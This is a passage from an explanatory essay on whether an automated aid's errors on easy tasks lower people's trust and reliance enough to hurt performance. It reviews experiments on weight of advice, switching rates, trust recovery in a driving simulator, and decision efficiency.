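The second comparison is more relevant. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as reliance. If trust and reliance are related in the same way after errors on easy tasks, a fall in trust should produce a fall in reliance only about half as large, measured in standard deviations. In the price forecasting study, trust was 3.3 points lower after an error on the supposedly easier task, or about a sixth of a standard deviation. Reliance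 would then fall by about a twelfth of a standard deviation, which would hardly affect anyone's decisions.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, measured reliance in a way that is easier to compare with r. Participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. They then saw an aid's answer and could change their own. The researchers counted how often participants switched when the aid disagreed with them. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

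Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. Switching rose by about 2 percentage points with each block of 50 trials in the first group and fell by about 3 in the second. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. From the first block to the last, reliance changed by 10 to 15 points after reliability changed by 50. The researchers excluded 59 of the 139 people they recruited, mostly or entirely for poor unaided scores, and those people might have relied on the aid differently. Even so, it is hard to see how moving ten errors from difficult tasks to easy ones would make people ignore an aid on an extra 62.5% of difficult tasks when halving its reliability had a much smaller effect.

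Teams working with recent AI systems rejected good advice even less often. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from two AIs. They failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped. This rate would be r in the analyst example. The teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first.

The one exception occurred when one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer. In those cases, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time, just above the 62.5% threshold. This happened because teams misplaced their confidence in the AI that agreed with them, not because of errors on easy tasks.

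The largest effect that a foolish-looking error had on behaviour was a 10-point drop in the share of people who chose the parenting chatbot. The example requires a much larger effect.

### After following bad advice

Small average effects could hide sharp reactions to particular errors. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) looked for such reactions from one task to the next. Their 1,511 participants read about couples who had met at a speed dating event, then estimated the chance that each couple would want a second date. After seeing the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, they could revise their estimate. Some participants learned the actual outcome after each couple.

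The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate - first estimate) / (AI's estimate - first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40%, sees the AI's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, she has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, which gives its advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the AI, and a negative weight means that she moved away from its estimate. Ahn and colleagues call this weight "behavioral trust", but it measures how people used the advice rather than how much they trusted it.

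Learning the outcomes increased reliance overall by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also made people's reactions more extreme. People who received feedback moved away from the AI's estimate in 6.57% of cases, compared with 3.17% without feedback, and went beyond it in 21.34%, compared with 8.48%.

When moving towards the AI's estimate had made a participant's answer worse, she relied on the AI less for the next couple and her error increased. Reliance fell only among people who learned the outcomes, as we would expect if it fell because they discovered that the advice had been bad. Errors on easy tasks are supposed to reduce reliance and performance in the same way.

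Lost trust may not explain all of the later error. Error also rose after the AI misled people who received no feedback, by roughly 0.11 on the researchers' standardised scale, compared with 0.38 for people who received feedback. The smaller rise narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), but if it is real, it must have another cause, because these people didn't know they had been misled. The analysis was exploratory and measured the effect only on the next couple.

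These participants had a better answer, gave it up and found out afterwards, so their errors were not the usual easy errors either. Errors that people fail to catch can therefore also reduce later reliance if feedback reveals them, and aid D would then lose some of its user's trust too. Even so, feedback reduced participants' errors overall in the first experiment and made no significant difference in the second.

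### How much an aid helps on difficult tasks

Distrust lowers accuracy a lot in the example because aid E is right about every difficult photograph, while the analyst alone is right about 60%. Ignoring an aid does less harm when the aid offers a smaller improvement. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports two experiments, each with 36 students, on how much an aid helps with easy and difficult tasks. The students saw shapes that ranged from an ellipse to a circle and decided whether each one resembled an ellipse or a circle. The two shapes in the middle of the range were the difficult ones. One aid was right 82% of the time and another 50%, and on some trials there was no aid.

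The researchers compared the speed of responses with and without an aid, using a ratio called the capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln(share of unaided responses made by time t) / ln(share of aided responses made by time t)

If people have answered 50% of unaided trials and 60% of aided trials after 600 milliseconds, C is 1.36. C is above 1 when the aid made decisions more efficient and below 1 when it slowed people down.

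In the first experiment, students used one aid for a whole session. Aided decisions were more efficient on difficult tasks than on easy ones, partly because wrong advice on easy tasks slowed people down. Even on difficult tasks, though, aided decisions were on average no more efficient than unaided ones. In the second experiment, the aid changed at random from trial to trial, and difficulty had no significant effect on efficiency. The researchers suggest that students could not form a stable impression of each aid and checked every recommendation instead.

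On difficult tasks, the better aid raised accuracy by only about 1 percentage point in the first experiment, which could be chance, but it clearly raised accuracy in the second. It did not clearly help on easy tasks in either experiment. The first experiment's analysis left out four students who had been right less than half the time when the better aid gave wrong advice on difficult tasks. These students probably followed the aid most, so excluding them may have hidden some of its benefit. The second experiment's analysis included everyone.

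Together, the experiments support the assumption that good advice matters more on difficult tasks, but they also show that the benefit can be small. If an aid improves accuracy on difficult tasks by only one point, an operator who ignores it will perform almost as well as one who uses it.

Wrong advice also did more harm on difficult tasks. In the first experiment, students were 8 points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice on difficult tasks, and 4 points less accurate on easy tasks.

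### How long distrust lasts

In the example, r is an average over all 40 difficult photographs. If the analyst rejects all of aid E's recommendations for the first ten and then follows it again, r is only 0.25. A complete loss of trust would have to last for more than 25 of the 40 photographs.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tracked how trust recovered in a driving simulator. Forty people used a system that steered the car while they watched videos. On the last of three drives, the car twice swerved strongly into the middle lane for about 20 seconds, an error that any driver would notice. Trust ratings fell by an average of 31% when the failures came early in the drive and 35% when they came late, a difference that could be due to chance.

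Among the 20 drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it recovered fully during the roughly 15-minute drive. The time they spent watching the road also returned to its earlier level. In the meantime, they lost some of the automation's benefit, which was being able to do something else. A count of correct answers does not measure that loss, or the time an analyst spends checking an aid she distrusts.

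The recovery was probably fast because drivers can see at every moment whether the car is staying in its lane. Other experiments have found slower recovery or none. In the spacecraft experiment, one group's trust was still lower than the other's at the end of a two-hour session. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier study, much like their own, in which trust kept falling even as the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%. But participants' accuracy improved, so they were presumably following the aid more while saying they trusted it less.

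### When each kind of error costs more

The share of difficult tasks can determine which kind of error does more harm. If only 20 of the analyst's 100 photographs were difficult, aid D's ten errors would leave it right on only half of those, which is worse than she does alone. She would then do better ignoring aid E entirely than following aid D. If 80 were difficult, the threshold for r would fall to 0.31, because she would have many more chances to reject good advice. The view that errors on difficult tasks do more harm is therefore safest for routine work with an occasional difficult case. Errors on easy tasks are a greater worry for specialists who see mostly difficult cases.

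The number of errors matters at least as much. If each aid made two errors instead of ten, easy errors would reduce performance more than difficult ones once r passed 0.125, because the harm from rejected advice would only have to exceed the harm from two difficult errors. A difference as large as the one in the parenting chatbot experiment would then be nearly enough for easy errors to do more harm. This is most likely when an aid seldom fails, provided that a few failures cause lasting distrust.

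Real aids usually make difficult errors too. Suppose an aid makes the same ten difficult errors as aid D and also ten easy errors. The analyst's total is then 88.8 - 6r, so any distrust leaves her worse off than with aid D, but by at most six answers. If the ten extra errors were difficult instead, the aid would be right about only half of the difficult photographs. She would lose ten answers if she kept following it and six if she stopped using it. In this example, the extra difficult errors lower her total by at least as much as the extra easy ones, however strongly she reacts.

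Whether lost trust lowers performance depends on how good the aid is at difficult tasks compared with the operator. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that aids may do more harm than good when their reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. No single threshold can apply to every operator, because an analyst who gets 60% of difficult photographs right can gain from an aid that gets 65% right, while one who gets 90% right may gain nothing from an aid that gets 85% right.

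Distrust can lower performance in this way only if the operator can refuse the aid. If the system acts on its own recommendations, or the operator has no time to judge difficult cases herself, r stays near zero whatever she thinks of the system. Errors on difficult tasks then have their full effect on performance, and errors on easy tasks do harm only if nobody corrects them. Even an operator who can refuse the aid may not do so when she doubts herself. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in their own ability. That confidence is likely to be lowest on difficult tasks.

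The danger is greater when she can switch the aid off altogether. If she switched off aid E, her r would be 1 and she would return to 82.8 correct answers, six fewer than with aid D.
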